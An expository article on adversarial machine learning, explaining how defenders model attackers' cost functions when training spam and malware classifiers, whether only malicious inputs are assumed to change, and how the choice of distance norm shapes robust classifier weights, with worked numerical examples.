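# Attacker cost functions in classifier evasion, and models in which only malicious inputs are modified

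## The evasion game and the attacker's cost function

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Security classifiers usually have two classes, malicious and benign, as spam filters, malware detectors and card-fraud models do. People whose inputs a classifier blocks have a reason to change those inputs until they pass. Changing them at test time, when the classifier has finished training and is in use, is an evasion attack. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the training examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, covers both.

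An attacker usually loses something by evading a classifier. A spammer who removes the product's name from an email may get it past the filter but sell nothing. An attacker's cost function assigns a number to such losses for every change the attacker could make. A defender who can write the function down, even roughly, can work out which changes are worthwhile for an attacker and train the classifier to account for them. The defender has to decide how to measure the size of a change and whose inputs can change. In one large family of models, only malicious inputs change.

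### Features and errors

A spam filter represents each email as a list of numbers, called features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The simplest scheme has one feature for each word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. A linear filter multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the email if the total exceeds a threshold. Words like "free" tend to get positive weights and words typical of ordinary correspondence negative ones, so adding a paragraph of office chatter to the end of an advertisement can get it past the filter.

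A false positive is a legitimate email that lands in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam email that gets through. Evasion produces false negatives directly. It can also produce false positives indirectly, because a defender who tightens the filter against disguised spam risks catching the legitimate mail that the disguise imitates.

### What a change costs

The cost function c(x, x') is the attacker's cost of changing an input's features from x to x'. The cost is never negative, and leaving the features unchanged costs nothing, so c(x, x) = 0.

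The natural starting point x is the ideal instance, the malicious input the attacker would send if there were no classifier. For spam, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, take this to be the email with the strongest sales pitch. Every edit weakens the pitch, and cutting the product's name weakens it more than cutting most other words. Defenders cannot observe ideal instances. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, instead use the malicious examples in the training data and treat each one as the revealed preference of a separate attacker. This is convenient, but spammers had the filters of the time in mind when they wrote their emails, so some of the examples are already disguised, and the attacker's cost is then measured from the wrong starting point.

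Li and Vorobeychik note that much of the evasion literature takes the cost to be a norm of the difference between the ideal instance and the input the attacker sends. If the features are word counts, and a spammer adds three copies of one word and deletes four of another, the four common norms assign different costs to that edit.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this edit |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of features altered | 2 |
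| l1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| l2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| l∞ | largest single change | 4 |

Strictly, l0 is not a norm, because doubling an edit does not double its l0 value. Many models square the l2 distance, which gives 25 here and means that doubling a change quadruples its cost. When features can only be 0 or 1, flipping k words has a cost of k under l0, l1 and squared l2, but a cost of 1 under l∞ however many words the spammer flips. Lowd and Meek use a weighted l1 cost, the sum of aᵢ|xᵢ − x'ᵢ|, where aᵢ is the cost per unit of changing feature i.

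A cost function does not have to be a distance. Distances are symmetric, but making an edit and reversing it often have different costs. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a spam message that contains a link to malware. Removing the link defeats the purpose of the message, whereas adding a harmless link has almost no cost.

### The best reply

Once the defender has fixed a classifier and the attacker knows it, the attacker's best response is the modification with the greatest gain after costs. In the simplest case, which Hardt and colleagues describe, acceptance is worth +1 to the attacker and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. The attacker therefore moves a rejected input to the lowest-cost accepted point if the move costs less than 2, and leaves all other inputs unchanged.

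The figure of 2 comes only from the choice of labels. In an application, it would be the value to the attacker of a delivered email or a cleared transaction. Some models instead use a budget, the largest total cost the attacker will accept. Either way, the attacker leaves malicious inputs deep inside the rejected region unchanged, because the cost of getting them accepted exceeds the gain or the budget, and moves those nearer the boundary just far enough to be accepted.

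### Other things called "cost"

The attacker bears the modification cost c(x, x'). The defender has a separate misclassification cost, which expresses how bad each kind of error is. For most people, losing a job offer to the spam folder is far worse than seeing one more advertisement, so designers of spam filters weight false positives heavily. Training also needs a loss function, such as the hinge loss or log loss, which turns a score and a true label into a penalty that an algorithm can reduce step by step. The loss function is a substitute for the number of errors, and many authors also call it a cost.

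Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, use separate notation for all of these, though their c is a misclassification weight and the modification cost is an Ω term. The distinction matters in practice. If a defender multiplies the penalty for false positives by ten, the spammer's cost of adding a word does not change, but the resulting filter will probably be more lenient, so the spammer will need to add fewer words.

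### The first game: Dalvi and colleagues

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set up the first game of this kind in *Adversarial Classification*. In their game, changing feature i from xᵢ to x'ᵢ has a cost to the attacker of Wᵢ(xᵢ, x'ᵢ), and the cost of a whole modification is the sum of these feature costs. The attacker cannot modify benign inputs, which they call negative instances.

The filter in their game is naive Bayes, which gives each word a log-odds contribution, ln[P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)], and flags an email when the total exceeds a threshold. Each possible edit lowers the total by some amount and has a cost, and the spammer wants the lowest-cost set of edits that brings the total to the threshold or below. This is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Dalvi and colleagues round the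 log odds to whole numbers so that dynamic programming can find the answer quickly. The spammer then sends the disguised email only if the edits cost less than delivery is worth.

The defender replies by working backwards. When an email x' arrives, the filter has to estimate how likely spammers were to send it, and the answer now includes every original spam email whose cheapest disguise is x':

P_A(x' | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x that the attacker would turn into x'

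The defender counts an original message as itself if the attacker would leave it unchanged. Because the model assumes that legitimate senders change nothing, the defender has to correct only the probability for malicious mail, not the corresponding one for legitimate mail.

In the main experiment the researchers used Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The spammer gained 20 for each spam email delivered. The experiment had three scenarios. In the first, each added word cost the spammer 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words before the cost exceeded the gain. In the second, each added character cost 0.1, and in the third, each word replaced with a synonym cost 1. The defender gained 1 for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam email. Blocking a legitimate email cost the defender 10, 100 or 1,000; the counts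 below are for 10.

| Attack | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked, ordinary / aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 2 / – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam email past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, about as many as the ordinary filter missed with no attacker present. Synonym substitution was harder to counter. Dalvi and colleagues also observed that the attack can reduce the defender's false positives. Spam now seldom arrives undisguised, so an email that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate. The effect is plausible, but on Ling-Spam it amounts to one or two emails.

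These figures, from 2004, are a best case for the defence. The simulated spammers followed the strategy that the defender had assumed, with a cost function the defender knew, and acted as if the filter were an ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep playing in the word-adding scenario, the defender's results swung back and forth between two values. Words that had disguised spam in one round appeared in so much of it that they no longer indicated legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped them, and a round later the words were useful again. In every round, the adversary-aware filter still did better than plain naive Bayes.

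### Why the defender moves first

In that cycle, the defender and the spammer each respond to the other's last move. The defender can instead choose a filter by anticipating how the spammer will respond to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds knowing that commitment.

The defender moves first in the game because the filter is already in place when the spammer starts to modify emails, as Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*. Brückner and Scheffer argue against the main alternative, a game in which both sides choose at once and settle on a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by deviating alone. Playing such an equilibrium protects the defender only if it is unique, the attacker plays it too, and the attacker has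 learned nothing about the filter beforehand. The last condition fails if the spammer can send test emails.

Assuming that the attacker fully knows the filter is still pessimistic, since email providers do not publish their filters in full. Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic, but their own theorems suggest that secrecy protects simple filters less than one might hope. They studied an attacker who can only submit inputs and see how the filter classifies them. Against a linear classifier with continuous features and a weighted l1 cost, this attacker can get as close as desired to the minimum evasion cost, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. If the features are yes-or-no and each change has the same cost, the attacker can get within twice the minimum.

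In a Stackelberg game, the players' interests can also conflict without being exact opposites. Brückner and Scheffer observe that a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the opposite of an email provider's goal of filtering accurately. In the spam experiment of Dalvi and colleagues, a delivered spam email gives the spammer a utility of 20, minus the cost of the disguise, while the filter loses 1. One side's gain therefore does not equal the other's loss, although both Hardt and colleagues and Benfield and colleagues list the game as zero-sum.

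### The two-level problem

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, write the game in a general form. The defender has n training inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, knows c, and publishes a classifier h. The attacker then picks a modification function Δ, which turns each input x into Δ(x). The defender's task is to

minimise over h: Σᵢ ℓ_h(Δ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

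where Δ minimises: Σᵢ [ ℓᵃ_h(Δ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + c(xᵢ, Δ(xᵢ)) ]

Here ℓ_h is the defender's loss and ℓᵃ_h is the attacker's, which is small when the classifier errs in the attacker's favour. The defender minimises the adversarial risk, which is the loss after attackers have made their best replies. If c were so high that Δ left every input unchanged, the problem would reduce to ordinary training. Both sums run over benign and malicious inputs, so the general form does not specify whose inputs change, which depends on c and the attacker's loss.

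Sometimes the attacker has several equally good replies, and some may hurt the defender more than others. Brückner and Scheffer have the defender prepare for the worst of them, but their further assumptions leave the attacker with only one best reply in the feature space, so there is no worst reply to single out. Benfield and colleagues removed those assumptions and reported more accurate predictions on later spam and fake reviews than the older model's. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) studies a spam model of this worst-case type, with email collections of up to 75,419 messages.

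The defender's problem is hard because evaluating each candidate classifier requires first solving the attacker's problem, and because a small change to the classifier can sharply change the attacker's response. For example, a spammer for whom evasion was barely worthwhile may give up and go back to the ideal instance, which abruptly changes the defender's loss. Papernot and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard in general, and Brückner and Scheffer note that two-level problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear.

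Hardt and colleagues proved that for general cost functions, including ones that are proper distances, even a good approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is also PLS-hard to find a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no change to a single label would improve. No efficient general method is known for local-search problems this hard.

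These are worst-case results, and the outcome can depend on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues also gave an efficient, near-optimal learning algorithm for separable costs, which have the form c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}, where c₁ is applied to the starting point and c₂ to the destination.

Papernot and colleagues present two other choices of c together. Brückner and Scheffer define the attacker's cost as the squared l2 distance between the original and modified inputs, regardless of the input's class. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, apply modification costs only to malicious inputs and keep benign inputs fixed.

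## Deciding whose inputs can move

Malicious inputs move towards acceptance in every model of evasion, but the models differ in how they treat benign inputs. A legitimate sender might leave an email alone or edit it to look safer, or an attacker might tamper with it so that the filter blocks it. The defender should decide which of these cases to model before choosing a distance, because the decision can raise or lower the best threshold.

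In a one-sided cost model, only malicious inputs can be modified, at a cost, and benign inputs stay as they are. In a two-sided model, inputs of both classes can be modified. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) gives the usual argument for the one-sided model, that an honest author has no interest in seeing a benign application classified as malware. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the same author may have a strong interest in making the application look less like malware and would then modify it.

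### Three ways to hold benign inputs still

The most direct way is to forbid the changes, as Dalvi and colleagues did in their spam game. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, do the same in a model of spam: spammers send their best reply to the filter, and legitimate senders send what they would have sent anyway. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) builds the ban into the training of a malware detector with parameters θ. For a batch of s programs, training tries to

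minimise over θ: (1/s) · [ Σ over malicious x of max L(θ, x', 1) + Σ over benign x of L(θ, x, 0) ]

Here L is the detector's loss, and the maximum is over all versions x' that the attacker could make of program x. Only the sum over malicious programs contains a maximum, so the detector trains on the highest-loss version of each malicious program and the original of each benign one.

Another way to keep benign inputs fixed is to make changing them too costly. The cost can be infinite. Dalvi and colleagues use infinite costs for impossible changes in a theorem about a simplified game, where every change costs either one unit or infinity. A finite cost is enough if it is at least as large as the gain from the change. However, a spammer and a bank may send emails with identical features, and a cost function c(x, x') that depends only on features assigns both of them the same costs. To keep only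 the bank's email unchanged, the cost must also depend on the true label, which the defender knows for the training examples.

The defender can also leave the prices alone and give the attacker nothing to gain from benign inputs. Dalvi and colleagues include this condition too: their attacker's utility from a benign email is zero however the filter classifies it. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, turn the gain into an adjustable number. Each input has a preference r, which is the value of acceptance to whoever controls the input, and that person chooses the x' that maximises

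r · 1[h accepts x'] − c(x, x')

where the bracket counts as 1 if the classifier h accepts x' and as 0 otherwise. A spammer has a positive r. A benign input with r = 0 stays where it is, because a change would cost something and earn nothing. With r = 1, a legitimate sender edits the email to get it through. With r = −1, the benign input moves towards rejection, as it would in the hands of an attacker who wanted it blocked.

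Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, describe the same choice in terms of what users want. In their general formula, users may want acceptance, a wrong classification or a correct one, and the cost of changing the input is subtracted in each case. For a spammer, acceptance and a wrong classification are the same outcome, so the two aims differ only for benign inputs. A defender choosing between those two models is therefore choosing how to model benign inputs.

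Setting the gain to zero works only if every change has a cost. If some changes cost nothing, the owner of a benign input is indifferent between making them and doing nothing, and Sundaram and colleagues assume the worst outcome in such ties. One common description of the one-sided model is therefore misleading. Papernot and colleagues write that the cost function of Li and Vorobeychik "only imposes costs for modifying the malicious data points". Read literally, this makes changes to benign inputs free, so an attacker who profited from any error could turn every benign email into something the filter blocks. In the actual model, benign inputs do not move at all. A programmer who implemented the sentence instead of the model would be training against a far stronger attacker than Li and Vorobeychik intended.

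The three methods lead to the same best replies, but zero gain fits most easily into the existing theory because everyone keeps the same cost function. Sundaram and colleagues prove that if this shared cost is a norm, the number of examples needed to learn a linear classifier with d features depends on d + 1, as in ordinary learning, whatever people's preferences are. If every input may have its own cost function, they construct a case with only two features in which no number of examples is enough. A model with two cost functions, one per class, is much less extreme than that construction, but the theorem for shared costs does not directly cover it.

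Preferences affect the difficulty of computing a classifier more than the amount of data needed to learn one. Suppose some linear classifier makes no errors on the training data after everyone has moved. With a shared norm as the cost, Sundaram and colleagues can find such a classifier in polynomial time if every malicious input prefers acceptance at least as strongly as every benign one. A one-sided model, in which only malicious inputs move, always meets this condition. With arbitrary preferences the problem is NP-hard, even for the l2 cost. The condition could fail if, for example, some legitimate senders valued delivery more than some spammers did.

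Keeping benign inputs fixed also gives the defender better information. Dong and colleagues study a filter that learns from one email at a time without knowing the spammers' costs. When a legitimate email arrives, the filter receives its true features, so the defender can calculate how a small change in the weights would have changed the loss. When spam arrives, the defender sees only the disguised version and the resulting loss, and has to learn by trying different weights.

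### How the choice moves the threshold

A small example isolates the effect of this choice. Suppose a filter gives each email a score and blocks the email if its score is above a threshold. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and malicious scores follow N(3,1). The classes are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad, and any sender who can modify an email can shift its score by up to 1.

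A spammer who best-responds shifts the score only if doing so gets the email accepted. The errors are the same as if every malicious score had fallen by 1, giving the distribution N(2,1). The best threshold is always halfway between the two class means after any shifts.

| Who the defender thinks will move | Best threshold | Mean error if the defender is right | Benign blocked if only malicious inputs move | Malicious missed if only malicious inputs move | Mean error if only malicious inputs move |
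|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Malicious inputs, downwards | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Both classes, against the defender | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| All senders, downwards | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |

A defender who expects both classes to move in the harmful direction chooses the same threshold as one who expects no attack, because the malicious mean falls to 2 and the benign mean rises to 1, leaving the midpoint at 1.5. If only malicious inputs actually move, the attack is weaker than the defender expected, but the filter still misses almost a third of the malicious inputs.

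If all senders lower their scores, the two means are still 3 apart, and the error returns to 6.7%, the same as without attacks. But about 24% of benign emails start with scores between 0.5 and 1.5, and their senders now have to edit them first. A filter that ignored attacks would have accepted these emails unedited. If legitimate senders do not cooperate, the new filter blocks 30.9% of their mail. Dong and colleagues made only spammers strategic because, they said, the most accurate filter may otherwise depend on legitimate senders manipulating their emails too.

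If both kinds of error are equally bad, the thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 do equally badly when only malicious inputs move. Few email providers would weigh the errors equally. If blocking a benign email is ten times as bad as missing an attack, the best threshold rises to about 2.15 for a defender who expects only malicious inputs to move, 3.80 for one who expects both classes to move against the defender, and 1.27 for one who expects all senders to move down. When only malicious inputs actually move, the filter at 3.80 misses 96% of attacks and blocks almost no benign mail, so it has little effect. The filter at 1.27 blocks 10% of benign mail and still misses 23% of attacks, which at ten to one is worse than having no filter.

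### Equal prices, unequal movement

A defender can end up with a nearly one-sided model without specifying one. Brückner and Scheffer penalized their simulated sender equally for changing spam and legitimate email, and in 2011 they counted the words it added to or deleted from each message. The penalty weight ρ sets how heavily changes count against the benefit of a lower spam score.

| Penalty weight ρ | Spam: words added | Spam: words deleted | Legitimate: words added | Legitimate: words deleted |
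|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At ρ = 4, the sender made about 32 changes to the average spam message and 3 to the average legitimate one. At ρ = 64, the average number of changes to a legitimate message rounded to 0.0. Brückner and Scheffer explain that the sender and recipient of a legitimate message both want it delivered.

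The sender's loss function also affects which messages move. In this experiment it was log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the spam score. The sender moves each message by an amount proportional to the slope of this function, divided by ρ. The slope is about 0.95 at a score of 3 and about 0.05 at a score of −3, so the sender benefits much more from lowering a high score than a low one. Most legitimate messages already have low scores, so their sender would gain almost nothing by lowering them further.

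Brückner and Scheffer also analyse a sender whose loss is simply z. The sender and recipient of a legitimate message still both want it delivered, but this common interest is not enough to keep legitimate mail unchanged. The loss has a slope of 1 at every score, so with equal cost factors the sender moves legitimate mail exactly as far as spam. This corresponds to the row of the threshold table in which all senders move down. In a further version, the sender's loss is the negative of the filter's, so the sender gains from every error and pushes legitimate mail towards the spam side. The choice of the attacker's loss function can therefore determine whose inputs move even when costs are identical, and a defender who picks one for mathematical convenience may not realise they have made that decision.

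Raising ρ until legitimate mail stops changing is a poor way to make a model one-sided. Between ρ = 4 and ρ = 64, the changes to spam also fell by half, from about 32 to 16 per message, so the defender would be training against a weaker spammer. Holding legitimate mail fixed avoids this. The counts are calculated for a single imaginary player who controls all the mail, legitimate and malicious, so they cannot establish how often real people rewrite their emails.

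### When honest people adapt

Most people don't write their emails with a spam filter in mind. Brückner and Scheffer mention one likely exception, the senders of legitimate newsletters, who have to avoid triggering the filter. A newsletter about mortgages or medicines shares much of its vocabulary with spam, and its publisher loses readers when it ends up in the spam folder.

In other applications, honest people normally adapt their inputs too. Levanon and Rosenfeld list loan approval, university admissions and hiring as cases where everyone wants the same decision, whether or not they deserve it. Dong and colleagues describe home buyers who sign up for more credit cards to raise their credit scores. A buyer who would repay the loan has as much reason to do this as one who would not. Researchers call these problems strategic classification. The standard model comes from Hardt and colleagues,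 who let honest people make best replies too.

"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of a school that has noticed that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses the number of books to select pupils, parents can buy an attic full of books nobody will read. Going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 books cost. This cost is separable, meaning that each state has its own price and the cost of a move is the increase in price, or zero if the price falls.

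Separable costs make the defender's problem much simpler. Suppose again that acceptance is worth 2, and that the cheapest point the school accepts has price m. Every applicant whose starting point has a price above m − 2 can reach that point at a cost below 2, and no other applicant can reach any accepted point at a cost that low. The other accepted points therefore don't affect who gets in, so the school can accept every point with a price of m or more and only has to learn m. Hardt and colleagues find m by trying candidate values derived from the training examples and keeping the one with the fewest errors.

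If a book costs 0.04, for example, parents will buy at most 49 to gain 2. A school that wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books should therefore require 150. Homes with 101 to 149 books then buy the difference, and homes with 100 or fewer buy none. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 more to get a place it would have received if nobody gamed the rule. The threshold of 0.5 in the email example is likewise stricter for everybody because everybody can move.

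Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Their model lets honest reviewers disguise themselves too, an assumption more plausible for school applicants than for restaurant reviewers. They also used a linear separable cost, under which some moves are free because a user can offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes such costs as unstable for testing, so its experiment on spam data used a mixed cost to evaluate the classifiers. The accuracy of a classifier that ignored movement fell from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Anticipating the movement correctly could bring accuracy back to about 80%.

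Wrongly assuming that honest people stay still is less dangerous than wrongly assuming that they adapt. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that strategic behaviour harms the learner only when the person should have been rejected, since accepting a deserving applicant who moved is still correct. In the email example, a defender with the one-sided threshold of 1.0 expects a mean error of 15.9%. If legitimate senders also move down, the filter blocks only 2.3% of their mail, and the mean error is 9.1%. That is better than the defender expected, though a threshold of 0.5 would have reduced it to 6.7%. A defender who relies on honest senders to move expects an error of 6.7% but gets 18.8% if they stay still.

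How many honest people adapt depends partly on the defender. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models a population of good and bad users facing institutions of varying strictness. Good users can adapt at a cost or stay as they are, while bad users can improve, fake improvement at a lower cost, or do nothing. An institution of medium strictness rejects only the bad users who do nothing, so good users have no reason to adapt. Strictness has a similar effect in the email example, where a threshold of 1.5 would block the original emails of 6.7% of legitimate senders and a threshold of 0.5 would block 30.9%. A defender who lowers the threshold because honest people might adapt gives many more of them a reason to do so.

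The distinction between improving and faking also limits what counts as evasion. Sundaram and colleagues assume that a move never changes the true label, which fits the unread books but not a borrower who pays off a debt and becomes a safer customer. A lender ought to count that change in the borrower's favour rather than correct for it as a disguise.

Honest people may change their inputs even when the classifier is secret. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people who cannot see the classifier will still try to improve their outcomes. Detectors of AI-written text may be a current example. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reported on writers who say that such tools falsely flagged their work and who wonder what triggered the result. These writers have a clear motive to change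 their style, but that is weaker evidence than a count of people who have done so. The recent papers on strategic users are mathematical models and do not provide that count.

Honest people may not even want the same outcome. Sundaram and colleagues describe the early rules for who should get a COVID-19 test. People who could work from home or take paid leave tended to want a test, but some people on low incomes without paid leave preferred to avoid one because they feared losing their income. No single direction of movement then fits the whole class, so the preference r has to vary from person to person.

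### When an attacker wants benign inputs blocked

The one-sided model also fails if somebody profits from false alarms. A detector that keeps blocking legitimate programs costs their makers money, and its users may eventually switch it off. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered harmless Windows programs so that malware detectors would flag them. These attacks succeeded about as often as attempts to disguise malware, and the altered programs did more damage than disguised malware when added to a detector's training data. The person altering a benign program need not be its author, but earlier papers had ignored such attacks because honest authors have no use for them.

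Changing the threshold does little against an attacker who can raise benign scores by 1 and lower malicious scores by 1. The threshold of 1.0, chosen for attacks that move only malicious inputs, then blocks half of all benign mail and gives a mean error of 32.9%. The best threshold, 1.5, only reduces the error to 30.9%. It is probably more useful to ask whether the attacker can modify benign inputs at all. A spammer normally cannot rewrite a bank's email on its way to the customer, but anyone can alter a copy of a free program and upload it.

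*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* keeps benign programs fixed during training, but notes that a malware author might create misleading benign programs to poison the data set. A defender concerned about such poisoning can keep an evasion model in which only malicious inputs change, and check separately where the training examples come from. If the attacker can alter benign inputs when the detector is in use, the evasion model must allow both benign and malicious inputs to change.

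### Signs of the wrong choice

Each assumption about whose inputs move implies a rate of missed attacks and a rate of false alarms, which the defender can compare with the rates observed after deployment. In the email example, a filter with a threshold of 1.0 misses 15.9% of attacks whether or not benign inputs move, but its false alarm rate varies. It blocks 15.9% of benign mail if legitimate senders do nothing, 2.3% if they edit their emails to get through, and 50% if an attacker raises their emails' scores. Overall accuracy would obscure this difference, so the defender has to measure both rates, which requires checking a sample of the blocked mail by hand.

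Senders who make a best reply stop changing their emails as soon as the filter accepts them, so their scores pile up just below the threshold. A one-sided model predicts a pile of malicious emails there. If legitimate emails also pile up there, and did not before the filter came into use, their senders have probably learned to adapt. A pile of legitimate emails just above the threshold suggests tampering.

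The defender can find some mistakes before deployment. They can count the changes that the simulated attacker makes to benign training examples, as Brückner and Scheffer did. If the simulated attacker changes these examples heavily but real senders have no reason to do so, the training problem is two-sided by accident. If it moves benign and malicious examples towards each other, and the threshold ends up where ordinary training would have put it, the two movements may have cancelled out, as in the example.

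Benign inputs also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Shops send different emails in December, and a new version of a programming tool can change the features of thousands of harmless programs at once. To help judge whether the filter caused a change in legitimate mail, the defender can compare that mail with mail that never passes through the filter. If both groups change in the same way, the defender should retrain on newer data before concluding that honest senders are adapting to the filter.

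## Choosing a distance, and what it does to the learned weights

After assuming that the attacker modifies only malicious inputs, the defender has to choose a norm to measure the size of each change. All the common norms assign higher costs to larger changes, but they differ in which features they make attractive to the attacker. The choice therefore affects the weights of a classifier trained to withstand the attack. Depending on the norm, training on the same data can produce a classifier that spreads its weights evenly or one that ignores most of its features.

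### The best reply to a linear score

For a linear filter with weights w and threshold T, the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who changes the features by δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) changes the score by w·δ. The attacker tries to lower the score as much as possible while keeping the cost of δ within the budget B.

Under an l1 cost, the sizes of the changes may add up to at most B. Each unit of change to feature i lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the attacker puts all of the change into the feature with the largest |wᵢ|.

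An l∞ budget of B lets the attacker change each feature by up to B, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker therefore lowers every feature with a positive weight by B and raises every feature with a negative weight by B.

An l2 budget lets the attacker move an input a straight-line distance of up to B in any direction. The change in score is the length of w times the distance moved times the cosine of the angle between w and the movement. The attacker therefore lowers the score most by moving directly against w, which changes each feature in proportion to its weight. A squared l2 cost gives the same direction of movement.

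| Cost | Attacker's best reply | Largest fall in score | Fall if w = (3, 1) and B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | change only the feature with the largest weight | B · max \|wᵢ\| | 3 |
| l2 | change each feature in proportion to its weight | B · √(Σ wᵢ²) | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| l∞ | change every feature by B | B · Σ \|wᵢ\| | 4 |

In each row, the fall is B times a norm of w. This norm is the dual of the one that measures the attacker's change. It is written ‖w‖\* and is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size 1 or less. The l1 and l∞ norms are duals of each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual.

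If an email's score exceeds the threshold by g, the attacker's minimum cost of getting it accepted is g / ‖w‖\*. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten makes both g and ‖w‖\* ten times as large, which leaves this cost unchanged. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so a defender gains nothing by shrinking them all together.

These replies assume that a feature can take any value. If each feature records whether a word occurs, the attacker can flip the most heavily weighted feature only once, then has to move on to the next. With k flips, the score falls by at most the sum of the k largest weights.

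### Two features and three classifiers

Suppose a filter has two features. Benign inputs have a mean of (0, 0) and malicious inputs a mean of (3, 1), and both features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad, only malicious inputs move, and B = 1.

For any weights w, the attack reduces the difference between the two mean scores by B‖w‖\*. The defender should choose the weights that maximise the remaining difference, measured in standard deviations of the score:

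(3w₁ + w₂ − B‖w‖\*) / ‖w‖₂

Geometrically, the best weights point from the benign mean towards the closest point to which the attacker could move the malicious mean. Under l2, that point is about (2.05, 0.68), on the straight line between the two means, so the best weights are (3, 1), as they are with no attack. Under l1, the attacker does best by lowering only the first feature, by 1, which moves the mean to (2, 1) and makes (2, 1) the best weights. Under l∞, the attacker can lower both features by 1 and reach (2, 0). The second feature then no longer separates the classes, so the best weights are (1, 0).

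The next table gives the mean error of each classifier under each attack. The threshold is always halfway between the mean scores after the attack, so that the differences come only from the weights.

| Weights | No attack | l2 attack | l1 attack | l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), best for no attack and l2 | 5.7% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 17.1% |
| (2, 1), best for l1 | 5.9% | 14.3% | 13.2% | 18.6% |
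| (1, 0), best for l∞ | 6.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Preparing for the wrong distance can produce a higher error than keeping the ordinary weights. A defender who prepares for an l1 attack but faces an l∞ attack has an error of 18.6%, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary weights. Preparing for l∞ but facing l1 gives an error of 15.9%, compared with 13.4%.

The same pattern holds with more features, as long as they are independent and equally variable. Without an attack, each feature's best weight is proportional to the difference between its two class means. An l2 attack shrinks all these differences in proportion, so the direction of the weights doesn't change. An l∞ attack subtracts B from every difference, so any feature whose difference is B or less gets zero weight. An l1 attack lowers the largest differences to a common ceiling, chosen so that the reductions total B. In the example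 the ceiling is 2. With an l1 budget of 2, the ceiling would be 1 and the best weights would be (1, 1).

Training methods behave similarly on less idealized data. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves, under some assumptions, that training one-layer models with common loss functions against l∞ attacks shrinks the weights of weak features more strongly than ordinary training does. The shrinkage is proportional to the amount by which the attacker's budget exceeds a measure of the feature's strength. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* analyses a linear game with symmetric, independent features and proves that every Nash equilibrium gives zero weight to the non-robust features. However, training that alternates between the best attack and the best classifier may never converge.

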